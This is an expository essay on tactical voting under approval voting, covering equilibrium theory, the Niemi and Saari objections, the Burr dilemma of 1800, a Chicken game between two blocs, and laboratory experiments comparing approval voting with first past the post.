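*Approval Voting: Three Examples* (De Sinopoli, Dutta and Laslier, 2005) describes an equilibrium in which one voter's only best reply is to approve their first and third choices but not their second. There are three voters and four candidates, whom this voter values at 1000, 867, 866 and 0. Each of the other two voters approves only their favourite a quarter of the time, and their top two the rest of the time. Against them, approving the first and third choices is worth 917.4 on average to this voter, compared with 917.0 for the favourite alone and 916.9 for the top two.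 The Condorcet winner, this voter's second choice, is elected with a probability of 1 in 64, and the Condorcet loser with a probability of 31 in 64. This equilibrium passes a demanding test of stability, and the only equilibrium that passes the same test under first past the post always elects the Condorcet winner.

The equilibrium survives small changes in the voters' preferences, and the construction extends to any odd number of voters. But the ballot with a gap is better by less than half a point in a thousand, and only because the other two voters randomise in exactly the right proportions. The example shows that approval voting can give a voter a reason to leave a gap, but it does not suggest that many voters will have one.

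Under several conditions, a voter has no reason to leave a gap, which means approving one candidate but not another they like more. Brams and Fishburn proved that no sensible ballot has a gap if the voter sorts the candidates, however many there are, into at most three levels of liking. They also proved that approval voting is the only single-ballot rule without rankings that has this property.

A voter who knows how everybody else has voted also has no reason to leave a gap, that is, to approve a candidate but not one they like better, provided officials break ties by an even lottery and the voter wants the highest average value. Endriss proved this for any number of candidates. For four candidates, Endriss also used a computer to check all 65 ways in which they can be leading, one vote behind or out of the race, and found only one in which a gap could conceivably help. In that case the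 voter's second and fourth choices lead, and the first and third are one vote behind. If the voter values the four candidates at 10, 7, 3 and 0, marking the first and third makes a four-way tie worth 5 on average, while marking the top two elects the second choice, worth 7. Whatever the values, either marking only the first choice or marking the top two is at least as good as the four-way tie.

The leader rule never produces a gap either, because it compares every candidate with the expected leader. A gap can help only a voter who is unsure which of two separate races the ballot will decide. Merrill and Nagel concluded that most strategic approval voting consists of shortening the list of approved candidates.

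### Does the Condorcet winner win?

Laslier's result assumes that marks go astray independently, so that knowing one candidate's score doesn't help predict another's. In a real election, more or fewer people who approve both A and B may turn out than expected, which raises or lowers both scores together. Durand and colleagues allow for this by making the number of voters random. Their model has three candidates and a large electorate, and voters can hold any ranking with any strength of preference.

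They prove that whenever there is a Condorcet winner, at least one equilibrium under approval voting elects that candidate. In an electorate similar to the hundred voters, A and C would be the main contenders and A would beat C by about 55 to 45, as under the leader rule. Unlike under the leader rule, voters who rank B second, behind A or C, would approve B only if they liked B enough.

First past the post also always has such an equilibrium, but it always has at least one that elects somebody else too, so the comparison between the two rules depends on how often approval voting has these bad equilibria. In one type of equilibrium, some voters' ballots depend on strength of preference. Durand and colleagues prove that approval voting has no bad equilibria of this type if people's feelings about their second choices follow the same symmetrical pattern in every group. In the other type, rankings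 alone determine the ballots. They searched 10,000 randomly generated electorates for bad equilibria of this type and found them in only 0.1 percent of the electorates with a Condorcet winner.

They also simulated campaigns that began with a random opening poll. After each new poll, some voters switched to their best ballot given that poll and earlier ones. When a Condorcet winner existed, that candidate won 99.96 percent of the time under approval voting, 66.1 percent under first past the post, and 49.5 percent under a rule that made everybody mark exactly two candidates.

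The figure for first past the post depends heavily on the random opening poll. In the simulation, voters who react to the polls vote only for the two contenders that the opening poll identifies, so those two remain the contenders throughout. One time in three, the Condorcet winner is not among them. Real opening polls partly reflect what voters want, so they would probably leave out the Condorcet winner less often. The approval figure is more informative because it shows that voters nearly always recover from a misleading opening poll.

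They also don't need to approve many candidates to do so. On average, 68 percent of the simulated voters approved only one candidate, and the winner was almost always the only candidate approved by more than half of the electorate. Approval voting also stayed well ahead of first past the post when half of the voters ignored the polls and approved only their favourite. If all voters did that, the two rules would give the same result.

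One of the three, Matías Núñez, had published a counterexample in 2010, an electorate for which approval voting has an equilibrium where the Condorcet winner loses. The equilibrium is of the type in which rankings alone determine the ballots. Such equilibria are possible because, when candidates' scores move together, the most likely tie need not be between the two highest scorers. Durand and colleagues show that in these equilibria the most likely tie is always between the highest and the lowest, which violates the ordering that the leader rule relies on. The later search suggests that electorates of this kind are rare, at least among randomly generated ones.

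With few voters, tactical approval voting may not elect the Condorcet winner. De Sinopoli, Dutta and Laslier give an example with three voters and four candidates. Each voter has a different favourite, worth 10 to them, and all three rank the same compromise candidate second, worth 3. The compromise candidate is the Condorcet winner, beating each rival by two votes to one. But when each voter rules out bad ballots, and assumes that the others do the same, all three approve only their favourites and the compromise candidate gets no votes. The three favourites tie, which is worth 3.67 to each voter on average. That is more than the 3 each would get from the compromise candidate, so it is not obvious that approval voting has failed them.

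De Sinopoli and colleagues mention a family of such small elections in which approval voting's only stable outcome never elects the Condorcet winner, while first past the post has a stable outcome that elects that candidate. These examples matter more for a committee than for a city, because committee members can work out one another's ballots.

### Niemi's objection

Brams and Fishburn's stronger result assumes that every voter sorts the candidates into two groups and is indifferent within each. Under that assumption, approval voting always elects a candidate whom no rival would beat head to head, and no other single-ballot rule without rankings always does. Niemi (1984), in *The Problem of Strategic Behavior under Approval Voting*, called the assumption "contrived and empirically unlikely". Niemi also showed that without it, tactical voters need not elect the Condorcet winner, and that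 the condition which may guarantee that winner's election sometimes requires them to vote for candidates they disapprove of.

The hundred-voter example supports Niemi's last point. A wins only because B's 25 supporters mark A, and some of them may strongly dislike A. If they marked only candidates they actually approved of, C could win. This is a fault if a mark is meant as an endorsement, but not if it means only that the voter prefers A to C.

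Brams and Fishburn replied in 1985, but Laslier notes that the debate was limited because very few results about equilibria were available then. Later results answer part of the objection. Endriss concedes that approval voters still have to strategise, but argues that they can usually confine themselves to the few ballots without gaps. Laslier's leader rule makes the remaining choice easy for anyone who has seen a reliable poll. Neither answer helps much without such a poll, and Niemi's complaint that approval voting prescribes no clear course for an honest voter still applies.

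### Saari and Van Newenhizen's objection

Saari and Van Newenhizen (1988) objected to this flexibility in *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems*. They proved that under any rule that offers more than one way to count the same ranking, there are electorates in which sincere ballots can produce every possible order of finish. In their example, six of fifteen voters rank the candidates A, C, B, five rank them B, C, A, and four rank them C, B, A. If all of them mark only their favourites, A wins with 6 votes to B's 5 and C's 4. If two of C's supporters also mark B, B wins with 7. If instead three supporters of A or B also mark C, C wins with 7.

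The problem persists even when voters broadly agree. Saari and Van Newenhizen proved that in some electorates approval voting could produce any order of the candidates, even though first past the post ranks them exactly as head-to-head majorities would. The result survives small changes in the electorate, so it does not depend on finely balanced numbers.

Brams, Fishburn and Merrill replied in *The responsiveness of approval voting* (1988) that this indeterminacy is a virtue, because two electorates with the same rankings can differ in how strongly people feel, and approval ballots let that difference affect the result. They added that Saari and Van Newenhizen's preferred method, the Borda count, which gives candidates points according to their place in each voter's ranking, is highly vulnerable to manipulation. Saari and Van Newenhizen answered in *Is approval voting an 'unmitigated evil'?*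 (1988) that the range of indeterminate cases is large, that minor changes in voters' decisions can change the outcome, and that small maverick groups could determine it.

The proof covers every sincere ballot the voters could cast, but doesn't show which ones they are likely to cast. If the fifteen voters follow the leader rule, starting from a poll of first choices, they settle on C, the Condorcet winner, with 9 marks to A's 6 and B's 5. The comparison with first past the post is also uneven, because it holds voters to their first choices under that system but lets them vary their ballots under approval voting. If they can vote tactically, the same fifteen voters can elect any of the three candidates under first past the post too. A wins if everyone votes for their favourite, B wins if C's four supporters switch to B, and C wins if B's five supporters switch to C.

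The objection is stronger where approval voters don't follow the race. If people mark whoever seems good enough to them, the winner can depend on how generous each group is with its approvals, and the equilibrium results don't rule this out.

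## Theory: two groups that must combine to block a third candidate

Approval voting stops C only if enough supporters of A or B also approve the other group's candidate, and each group would rather the other did so.

Suppose A's 30 supporters act as one bloc and B's 25 as another. Each bloc values its own candidate at 10, the other bloc's candidate at 6 and C at 0. C's 45 supporters mark only C. Under approval voting, a bloc can share its approvals by marking both A and B, or keep them by marking only its own candidate. In the table, the value to A's bloc comes first.

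| | B's bloc shares | B's bloc keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A's bloc shares | A and B tie on 55: 8 and 8 | B wins with 55: 6 and 10 |
| A's bloc keeps | A wins with 55: 10 and 6 | C wins with 45: 0 and 0 |

The 8s are averages, because a coin toss settles the tie and gives each bloc 10 or 6. Game theorists call this pattern Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A bloc that shares is like the driver who swerves, and a win for C is like the crash that happens if neither does.

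The game has two equilibria in which one bloc shares, the other keeps and C loses. Each bloc prefers the one in which the other gives way, and the payoffs give no reason to expect one over the other. In a third equilibrium, neither bloc can predict what the other will do. If B's bloc shares with probability q, A's bloc can expect 8q + 6(1 − q) from sharing and 10q from keeping, and these are equal when q is 0.75. The same holds for B's bloc, so each shares with probability 0.75. C wins when both keep, which happens 1 time in 16. Real blocs don't choose at random, so the 0.75 makes more sense as a measure of how confident each side is that the other will give way.

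C's chances depend heavily on how much the blocs like each other's candidate. If each bloc values its second choice at only 2, the tie is worth 6 and sharing is worth 6q + 2(1 − q). The two choices have equal value when q is one third, and C then wins 4 times in 9. In general, if the favourite is worth 1, the second choice v and C 0, C wins with probability ((1 − v)/(1 + v))².

### The same blocs under first past the post

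When each voter has one vote, a bloc can back its own candidate or the other bloc's. If both back A, A wins, which is worth 10 to A's bloc and 6 to B's. If both back B, the values are reversed. C wins if each bloc backs its own candidate. C also wins if each backs the other's, because A then has only 25 votes and B only 30. Game theorists call this a coordination game because the two blocs must back the same candidate to block C.

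Let p be the chance that B's bloc backs B. A's bloc then expects a payoff of 10(1 − p) from backing A and 6p from backing B, and these are equal at p = 0.625. If each bloc backs its own candidate with this probability, both do so 39 percent of the time and both switch to the other's candidate 14 percent of the time. Their votes are split in both cases, so C wins about 53 percent of the time.

| Value of the second choice | Approval voting: chance each bloc shares | Approval voting: chance C wins | First past the post: chance each bloc backs its own candidate | First past the post: chance C wins |
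|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 95% | 0.3% | 53% | 50% |
| 6 | 75% | 6% | 62.5% | 53% |
| 2 | 33% | 44% | 83% | 72% |

Approval voting does better in every row because C wins only if neither bloc gives way, whereas under first past the post C also wins if both do. With a second choice worth 6, each bloc can expect 7.5 under approval voting and 3.75 under first past the post. The ratio is two to one whatever the second choice is worth. But the more the blocs dislike each other's candidates, the less C's chances differ between the two systems.

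### What the bloc game leaves out

People in real blocs decide separately. As under first past the post, help from 16 of B's 25 supporters or 21 of A's 30 is enough to defeat C, so C can lose even if some supporters hold out. If each of the 55 independently shared with probability 0.75, C would win only about 3 times in 1,000. If each shared with probability one third, C would win more than 99 times in 100. In large blocs, chance variation averages out, and the result depends on whether the proportion who share passes a threshold of about two thirds.

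The game also depends on the exact tie at 55. Suppose that three of C's supporters also mark A. If both blocs share, A wins 58 to 55, so A's bloc no longer risks anything by sharing, and sharing stops C from winning if B's bloc marks only B. B's bloc can foresee this and exploit it by marking only B, who then wins with 55 to C's 45 and A's 33. Voters who followed the leader rule, instead of trying to outguess a rival bloc, would elect A.

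Under the leader rule, the 27 C supporters who prefer A to B also approve A once C looks beaten, and A then wins even if the A and B blocs approve only their own candidates. But these 27 approve only C while they think C can win, which is when those blocs most need their help.

Finally, in the model the two blocs choose at the same time, without talking. In a real campaign, a bloc can gain by committing early. If A's campaign convinces everyone that its voters will mark only A, B's bloc gets 6 by sharing and 0 by keeping, so it shares. B's campaign can try the same thing, and if both are convincing, C wins.

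A reliable poll removes the problem if it shows that C could win and makes clear which challenger is ahead. If A is ahead, B's supporters can see that only approvals for A will stop C, and A's supporters have no reason to approve B as well. If A and B are level, the poll doesn't settle which group should approve the other's candidate. A poll that puts both comfortably ahead of C can do harm, as in the leader-rule example, because their supporters stop approving both, especially if it is the last poll before the vote.

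### The Burr dilemma

The political scientist Jack Nagel (2007) examined the problem from the candidates' side in *The Burr dilemma in approval voting*. He described two candidates who appeal to the same group of voters while a third draws support from everybody else. Each of the two gets the most votes if the whole group approves both, so each has an incentive to ask for shared support. But if everyone in the group does this and nobody outside it approves either candidate, the two can at best tie. Each therefore wants some supporters to approve nobody else. If both succeed, the third candidate may win, and the risk grows if each side retaliates against the other's single approvals. In the extreme case, everyone in the group votes for only one candidate, as under first past the post.

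Candidates are likely to play Chicken more aggressively than their supporters do. A voter may be almost as happy if the other challenger wins, but an ambitious politician may find that little better than losing to the third candidate. In the formula above, such a politician's v is close to zero, so a bloc that followed the politician's instructions would almost never share.

Nagel had been less pessimistic twenty years earlier, when he and Merrill preferred approval voting to first past the post even though they found that coalitions increase their members' incentive to approve fewer candidates. By 2007 he was urging researchers to pay more attention to instant runoff voting, in which voters rank the candidates and the count repeatedly eliminates the one with the fewest first places, and to the Coombs rule, which instead eliminates the one with the most last places.

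### The election of 1800

Nagel named the dilemma after Aaron Burr, Thomas Jefferson's running mate in 1800. Under the original American constitution, each presidential elector had to vote for two people. The candidate with the most votes became president if a majority of electors had voted for them, and the runner-up became vice-president. The National Archives' *1800 Electoral College Results* records 73 votes each for Jefferson and Burr, 65 for the sitting president, John Adams, 64 for Adams's running mate, Charles Pinckney, and one for John Jay.

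The Federalists, Adams's party, had handled the problem well. One of Rhode Island's four electors voted for Jay instead of Pinckney, so Adams would have finished one vote ahead if the Federalists had won. Jefferson's Republicans expected something similar. In a letter to Burr dated 15 December 1800, included in Teaching American History's *Contested Elections & Electoral Reform* (2023), Jefferson passed on rumours that electors in South Carolina, Tennessee and Georgia would withhold votes from Burr, and reckoned that Burr would still beat Adams by four or five. He complained that "it was badly managed not to have arranged with certainty" what had been left to chance. He had also worried that too many electors might drop Burr, which would "frustrate half the republican wish" by letting a Federalist take second place.

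That had happened to the Federalists four years earlier. According to *Approval voting in the first four USA presidential elections 1788-1800*, Adams won in 1796 with 71 votes, Jefferson came second with 68 and Pinckney third with 59. At least twelve of Adams's electors must not have voted for Pinckney, and ten more votes would have put him ahead of Jefferson. Distrust also divided the Republicans that year. According to Monticello, the museum at Jefferson's former home, the party organiser John Beckley suspected Burr of campaigning mainly for himself and asked James Madison whether half of Virginia's second votes should go to George Clinton instead. Burr finished with 30 votes.

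In 1800 every Republican elector voted for both Jefferson and Burr, and the tie sent the choice to the Federalist-controlled House of Representatives. The House took 36 ballots to elect Jefferson, according to the National Archives' *Tally of Electoral Votes for the 1800 Presidential Election*. Many Federalists saw Jefferson as their chief enemy and preferred Burr, but Alexander Hamilton urged them in a letter of 23 December to back Jefferson as the lesser evil. The Twelfth Amendment of 1804 gave electors separate votes for president and vice president.

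Nagel calls this system a variant of approval voting. Unlike approval voting, it limited electors to two votes and required them to cast both. The limit probably mattered little in 1800, when there were only five candidates and few electors would have wanted to vote for a third. The requirement to cast both votes matters more, but an elector could get around it by giving the second vote to somebody with no chance of winning, as the Rhode Island elector did.

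The vice-presidency is the more serious difficulty. The Republicans were not a divided majority, because the party had designated Jefferson as its first choice, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Thomas Jefferson, Aaron Burr and the Election of 1800* notes. If only the presidency had been at stake, all 73 Republican electors could have voted for Jefferson alone, and he would have beaten Adams by 73 to 65. They also voted for Burr because they wanted to fill the second office. *The "bullet voting" bugaboo* counters that coming second in any election is a kind of consolation prize, but few voters would risk their favourite's victory to help an ally finish second.

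The Republicans' quarrel did not let Adams win, because Jefferson and Burr took the top two places. The 1800 election is good evidence that two allies who share all their votes can end up in a tie that neither wanted, but much weaker evidence that escalating retaliation between allies would let a minority candidate beat both.

### How often should the dilemma arise?

Critics of approval voting expect the spiral to be normal. FairVote (2011), an American group that campaigns for instant runoff voting, objected that approving a second candidate can help defeat your first, which violates what voting theorists call "later-no-harm". It predicted that consultants and commentators would soon tell people to mark only one name. In its example, seven of ten voters like Jill best, three like Jack best and none like Harry best. Five of Jill's supporters also mark Jack, but Jack's supporters mark only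 him, so he wins by 8 approvals to 7.

Jill's supporters made a mistake in this example. Harry could not win, so they had nobody to block. If they had all approved only Jill, she would have won 7 to 3. FairVote is right that well-informed voters can exploit others who needlessly approve two candidates, but approving only one can do damage only when the third candidate is strong.

A case from Burlington, Vermont, comes closer to that. Using the ranked ballots from one of the city's mayoral elections, Sightline's *Don't Let This Voting Theorist Kill Your Electoral Reform Momentum* (2017) calculated that if voters had approved everyone they ranked, the Democrat, Montroll, would have won with 6,589 approvals to 5,694 for the Progressive, Kiss, and 5,380 for the Republican, Wright. Sightline thinks that the other two campaigns would have anticipated this, and that Wright would probably have won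 instead. It bases its forecast partly on professional and student elections in which most voters marked one name. But if everyone had marked only one name and Wright had led the polls, Montroll's and Kiss's supporters would have had a strong reason to approve each other's candidate. The forecast assumes that they would drop their second choice for tactical reasons but would not add it back when they had a tactical reason to do so.

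Advocates make a similar complaint about Nagel's argument. According to *"Burr's dilemma" flaw in Approval voting system*, it is illogical to assume that only the supporters of A and B would vote tactically. C's supporters can too, as Hamilton advised the Federalists to do. The point about treating voters consistently is fair, but the Federalists in the House already knew that their own candidate had lost, which C's supporters usually don't know on polling day.

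Smith and Smith, who favour range voting (in which voters score each candidate, for example from 0 to 99), accept that the dilemma is real. They search past elections and find one in which it would probably have done harm, the Portuguese presidential election of 1986. By their count, three elections would have gone wrong under instant runoff voting for a different tactical reason, but they concede that the sample is too small to prove anything. The count also depends on guessing how campaigns would have behaved under a rule that was not in use. Advocates' simulations give every voter the same tactical logic, so they cannot show what happens when two campaigns stop cooperating.

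The constitution required electors in the first three presidential elections to name two people, so their ballots don't show how many would have preferred to name one. The fact that every elector used both votes therefore doesn't support the conclusion in *The "bullet voting" bugaboo* that single approvals were rare.

### When the majority disagrees about facts

In all these arguments, A's and B's supporters have different preferences, which new information would not change. In *One Person Many Votes*, Laurent Bouton and Micael Castanheira model a majority whose members want the same thing but disagree about which candidate can deliver it. A is better for all of them in some circumstances, and B is in others. Each majority voter has some private information favouring one candidate but knows that it may be wrong. A win for the better candidate is worth 1 to them, a win for the other 0, and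 a win for C −1. C's supporters are a minority who mark only C, and the total number of voters is random.

Bouton and Castanheira prove that in a large electorate this election has only one equilibrium under approval voting, and that the better candidate almost certainly wins it. Their proof first rules out the whole majority marking A alone, because voters who think B is better could add B without hurting A's chances against C. It also rules out the whole majority marking both, because A and B would then be level and far ahead of C, and each voter would do better to drop the candidate they think worse. They use the same reasoning to answer Nagel, arguing that the tie of 1800 needed a few electors under party discipline and that in a mass election somebody would always break it.

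In between, everyone in the majority marks the candidate they think is better, and some mark the other as well. If B falls too far behind, even people who think A is better want to help B. They reason that A will win anyway if A really is better, but that B will need the votes if they are mistaken. This is the main difference from the bloc game, where A's supporters would be glad to see B fall behind.

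How many people approve both A and B depends on C's strength and on how good the information is. The table shows the approvals when A is in fact the better candidate.

| C's support | Majority voters who think A better, B better | Majority voters who mark both | Approvals for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 45%, 30% | None | 45%, 30%, 25% |
| 40% | 36%, 24% | 57% | 49.7%, 44.5%, 40% |
| 40% | 48%, 12% | 86% | 58.3%, 53.2%, 40% |

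If C has 25 percent of the vote, the majority can split between A and B and still defeat C. If C has 40 percent, a split of 36 to 24 would elect C, so more than half of the majority mark both A and B. Better information leads more voters to mark both, because when most people recognise the better candidate, a close race between A and B becomes unlikely and voters worry more about C. If voters differ in how sure they are, the confident ones mark one name and the undecided ones mark both.

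Under first past the post, the same electorate has at least three equilibria. In two of them, the whole majority votes for A or the whole majority votes for B, so voters' information about which is better doesn't affect the result. In the third, majority voters each choose whichever of A and B they think is better, and with the 36 to 24 split, C wins whenever C's support exceeds 37.5 percent.

The approval result weakens once some voters have fixed preferences. Suppose that 55 percent of the electorate want A whatever the facts, 5 percent want B and 40 percent want C. In one equilibrium, A's supporters approve both A and B, B's supporters approve only B, and B wins with 60 percent to A's 55. Every ballot that helps A also helps B, so A could catch B only if hardly any of B's supporters voted. A close race between B and C is more likely, so A's supporters keep approving B. This is again a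 game of Chicken, in which the larger bloc gives way to a much smaller one.

The share of such voters needed to make this possible shrinks as C's support grows. Bouton and Castanheira calculate that if C has 25 percent, the bad equilibrium appears when about 18 percent of the majority want B regardless of the facts. If C has 40 percent, just over 3 percent of the majority is enough, and at the 45 percent that C has in the hundred-voter example, the threshold is below 1 percent. The version of the paper published in 2012 therefore states the result for cases where the common value component is "strong enough", meaning that the majority's shared interest outweighs its differences of taste.

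Bouton and Castanheira expect few voters to have fixed preferences where C is strong, because the majority would then be a single party choosing between two similar candidates. That is plausible when both candidates belong to one party, but it does not fit the 1970 New York Senate race. The two liberal candidates in that race came from different parties, and Buckley's 39 percent would put the threshold at about 4 percent of the people who voted against him. Above the threshold, voters may still reach the good equilibrium, but the theory no longer guarantees it.

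## Laboratory elections

Experimenters test these models by paying volunteers, usually students, an amount that depends on who wins. The payments assign each volunteer a ranking of the candidates. For a volunteer who will earn $1.60 if Orange wins, $1.20 if Green wins and $0.30 if Blue wins, a vote for Green under first past the post is tactical, whatever reason the volunteer gives. The experimenter can also tell whether an approval ballot has a gap.

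### Eight voters against six

In *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections* (1993), Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues studied a divided majority under first past the post. Polls before the vote significantly reduced how often the majority's last choice won. Groups that voted repeatedly also used earlier results to unite behind one of the majority's two candidates. The winner was usually whichever of those two the ballot listed first. The order of names was unrelated to anyone's earnings, but it gave the majority a way to choose between the two.

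The same four economists then compared first past the post with approval voting and the Borda count, in which each voter gave two votes to one candidate and one vote to another. Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues (1996), in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections*, used groups of fourteen with these payoffs:

| Voters in each group | Orange wins | Green wins | Blue wins |
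|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.60 | $1.20 | $0.30 |
| 4 | $1.20 | $1.60 | $0.30 |
| 6 | $0.60 | $0.60 | $1.90 |

This is a small version of the hundred-voter example, with the two challengers equally popular. Eight of the fourteen voters rank Blue last, but Blue wins by 6 votes to 4 and 4 if everyone votes for their favourite. All the voters saw the whole table, so they knew how many people had each set of preferences, but not who those people were. Each group held eight elections, and then the experimenters shuffled everyone into new groups. In half of the sessions, voters took part in a non-binding poll before each election. In all, 168 people voted in 288 elections.

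Under first past the post, about 37 percent of the majority's ballots went to the voter's second choice. The figure would have been 50 percent if one camp had always deserted its candidate and the other had always stayed loyal. Most groups needed a few elections to reach that pattern. In three of the six groups without polls, one majority candidate took the lead early and won every later election. In another group, two people kept voting for the trailing candidate, and the last six elections all ended with Green and Blue tied at six votes each. The majority had eight voters, so its leading candidate could still have won with one holdout.

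In one group, several of Blue's supporters also voted tactically by choosing the weaker majority candidate. This encouraged that candidate's former supporters to return, and Green and Blue tied for first place in each of the next two elections.

Polls helped the majority when they showed one of its two candidates ahead of the other. This happened in 44 of the 48 polls under first past the post, and the one ahead won or tied for first in 41 of the elections that followed. The other four polls showed a tie between the two. Blue won three of those elections and tied in the fourth.

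### Approval ballots in the same groups

Under approval voting, 46 percent of the majority's ballots approved both Orange and Green without polls, and 37 percent did so with them. If half of each majority camp did this, all three candidates would get six approvals. The results were close to this. In the sessions without polls, 36 of the 48 approval elections ended in a tie or a one-vote win. The third-placed candidate in those sessions received 29 percent of approvals on average, compared with 10 percent of the votes under first past the post.

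Such close races are one of the equilibria in Myerson and Weber's theory. In this equilibrium, majority voters have to be indifferent between approving only their favourite and approving both Orange and Green. This requires an Orange–Green tie to be 9/4 times as likely as a tie between Blue and the voter's second choice. On a scale where the favourite is worth 1 and Blue 0, the cut-off for approving the second choice is then 9/13, or 0.69, which is exactly what the second choice was worth to these voters.

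Polls were much less informative under approval voting. In 43 polls a single candidate led, but that candidate won the following election outright only 23 times. Blue led five polls, but lost four of the elections that followed and tied the fifth. Majority voters approved both majority candidates more often when Blue had just led. This response gave everyone a reason to mislead the pollsters. Blue's supporters wanted Blue to look weak, so that the majority would stop sharing approvals, while a supporter of Orange wanted Blue to look strong, so that Green's supporters would approve Orange. Nearly half of the poll answers from Blue's supporters, and almost a quarter of the majority's, were ballots that would make no sense in a single election. The leader rule depends on a reliable poll, but in these groups the incentives it created made polls less reliable.

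The table shows how often the Condorcet loser won, counting a tie as a share of a win. Its last two rows come from a later experiment.

| Experiment | First past the post | Approval voting | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 voters, 3 candidates, no polls | 26% | 19% | 10% |
| 14 voters, 3 candidates, polls | 20% | 15% | 11% |
| 7 voters, 4 candidates, preferences known | 35% | 17% | 7% |
| 7 voters, 4 candidates, preferences unknown | 47% | 24% | 9% |

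In the first experiment, the gap between first past the post and the other two rules is only marginally significant (p = 0.064). It also depends on when the election took place. In the groups without polls, Blue won 40 percent of the first four elections under first past the post and 24 percent under approval voting, but 12.5 and 14 percent of the last four. Approval voting protected the majority while its voters were still working out whom to support. Once they had, first past the post blocked Blue about as well. The failure that Nagel feared did happen under approval voting, but Blue never won by more than one vote.

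### Finding a compromise candidate

In those groups, any defeat for Blue was a success for the majority, because Orange and Green were equally good overall. *The Problem of the Divided Majority* (Granic, 2016) tested whether voters could also find the best alternative. Each group had seven voters and four candidates. Three voters liked B best, and the other four ranked B last but were split evenly between A and C. Everybody's second choice was D, who would have beaten any rival head to head. Voters earned 100 units if their favourite won, 80 if D won, and 60 or 40 if another candidate won.

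The experiment, with 336 participants in Konstanz, tested each voting rule in two versions. Voters knew everyone's preferences in one version, and only their own preferences and the results of earlier elections in the other.

When voters knew one another's preferences, D won 54 percent of elections under first past the post and 75 percent under approval voting. When they did not, D still won 62 percent under approval voting but only 9 percent under first past the post. D was nobody's favourite, so voters who began by supporting their favourites gave D no votes, and the early results gave no sign that D could win. Approval ballots that included a second choice showed D's support straight away. Over a series of elections, majority voters under first past the post learned to defeat B, usually by uniting behind A or C.

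This failure differs from electing the Condorcet loser, and it would not appear in a record of who won. It also shows how much the results depend on the chosen preferences. Granic designed the electorate so that one candidate was an obvious compromise, which favours any rule that records second choices.

### Voters who want the same thing

Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer (2013), in *Divided Majority and Information Aggregation*, tested the model in which majority voters share a goal but disagree about which candidate can achieve it. At the University of Bonn, 432 students voted in fixed groups of twelve for 100 elections. Each election had a red, a blue and a grey candidate. The students formed the majority, and a computer cast seven or nine votes for grey. The computer chose a red or a blue jar at random without revealing which, and each student saw one ball from it. In most versions,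 the ball's colour matched the jar's two times in three. Everyone in the group earned 200 euro cents if the winner's colour matched the jar, 110 if the other colour won and 20 if grey won.

On average, eight of the twelve balls match the jar. If everyone votes for the colour of their ball, the correct colour will usually beat seven grey votes but lose to nine. Under first past the post, students facing seven grey votes voted for the colour of their ball 91 percent of the time. Against nine, almost everybody did so at first. If they had continued, grey would have won more than 70 percent of the time. All six groups eventually united behind one colour, but that colour only began to get enough votes reliably between the 21st election and the 83rd, depending on the group. Grey still won 10 percent of the time in the last fifty elections. Uniting also had a drawback, because a group that always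 elects blue picks the wrong colour half the time.

Approval voting allowed some students to pass on what they knew while others concentrated on defeating grey. The table shows average earnings in euro cents.

| Computer's votes for grey | First past the post, elections 1–50 | First past the post, elections 51–100 | Approval voting, elections 1–50 | Approval voting, elections 51–100 | Ballots approving both, elections 51–100 |
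|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 137 | 139 | 167 | 184 | 24% |
| 9 | 101 | 148 | 147 | 169 | 52% |

Approval voting elected grey less often and the correct colour more often in every comparison. As in the fourteen-voter groups, its advantage against the larger minority shrank, from 46 cents to 21, as the first-past-the-post groups learned to coordinate.

In theory, if all the students had followed the same strategy, 36 percent of ballots would have approved both colours against seven grey votes, and 70 percent against nine. The students approved both less often because they specialised. Some approved both colours in every election, and others approved only the colour of their ball. Bouton and colleagues then proved that such specialisation can itself be an equilibrium. Against seven grey votes, three people approve both colours and nine approve only the colour of their ball. Red and blue share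 fifteen approvals, so one of them must have at least eight, and grey cannot win. This means 25 percent of ballots approve both colours, almost exactly the share observed. With nine grey votes, the equilibrium share is 58 percent, somewhat above the 52 percent observed.

Nobody told the students who should specialise in what, but 100 elections in a fixed group gave them time to work it out. Voters in a city could not settle into roles like this, but they wouldn't need to, because in a large electorate it is enough if roughly the right proportion approve both.

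Few approval ballots had gaps, where the voter marked one candidate but left out another they had more reason to want. In the last fifty elections, on average between 4 and 5 percent of approval ballots had a mark only for the colour opposite to the voter's ball.

In another version, eight of the nine balls in the blue jar were blue, so blue balls were more common overall. If everyone had voted for the colour of their ball, blue would have won too often. To correct for this under first past the post, students with a blue ball should, in theory, have voted red 8.5 percent of the time. In five of the six groups, they did so 8.4 percent of the time in the last fifty elections. Probably no student calculated this figure, so they must have learned to vote this way mostly from repeated results.

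### Calculation and habit

*Strategic, Sincere, and Heuristics Voting under Four Election Rules* (Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues, 2010) reports on repeated laboratory elections with five candidates. Subjects had single-peaked preferences, meaning that they liked a candidate less the further the candidate was from their own position on a scale such as left to right. Rational choice theory predicted individual ballots very well under first past the post and approval voting, but poorly under a two-round system, in which the leading candidates advance to a second vote. Van der Straeten and colleagues concluded that people vote strategically when the calculation is easy, and otherwise use simple rules of thumb or vote for their favourite.

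One such rule, which Granic takes from their work, is to decide which two candidates are most likely to win and vote for whichever of them the voter prefers. Under first past the post this usually gives the same ballot as weighing all the possible ties, so accurate predictions from a model in which voters weigh the ties don't prove that subjects did so. The two methods can differ when the voter's favourite is not far behind those two candidates, because under the rule of thumb the voter deserts the favourite even if weighing the ties would favour staying loyal.

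In *Information and Strategic Voting*, Tyszler and Schram varied what voters in a three-way contest under first past the post knew about one another's preferences, and found that the amount of strategic voting depended on this information.

### Why one experiment favours first past the post

*Voting systems and strategic manipulation* (Bassi, 2015) is less favourable to approval voting. It compares first past the post, approval voting and the Borda count using a "level-k" model, which classifies people by how many steps ahead they reason. A first-step voter responds to voters who do not think strategically, a second-step voter responds to first-step voters, and so on. Best responses and sincere votes were both most common under first past the post and least common under the Borda count. *Evaluating the Properties of a First Choice Weighted Approval Voting System* (Butler and Lin, 2020) cites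 the experiment, which used students at New York University, as evidence that first past the post is less manipulable and more socially efficient than approval voting.

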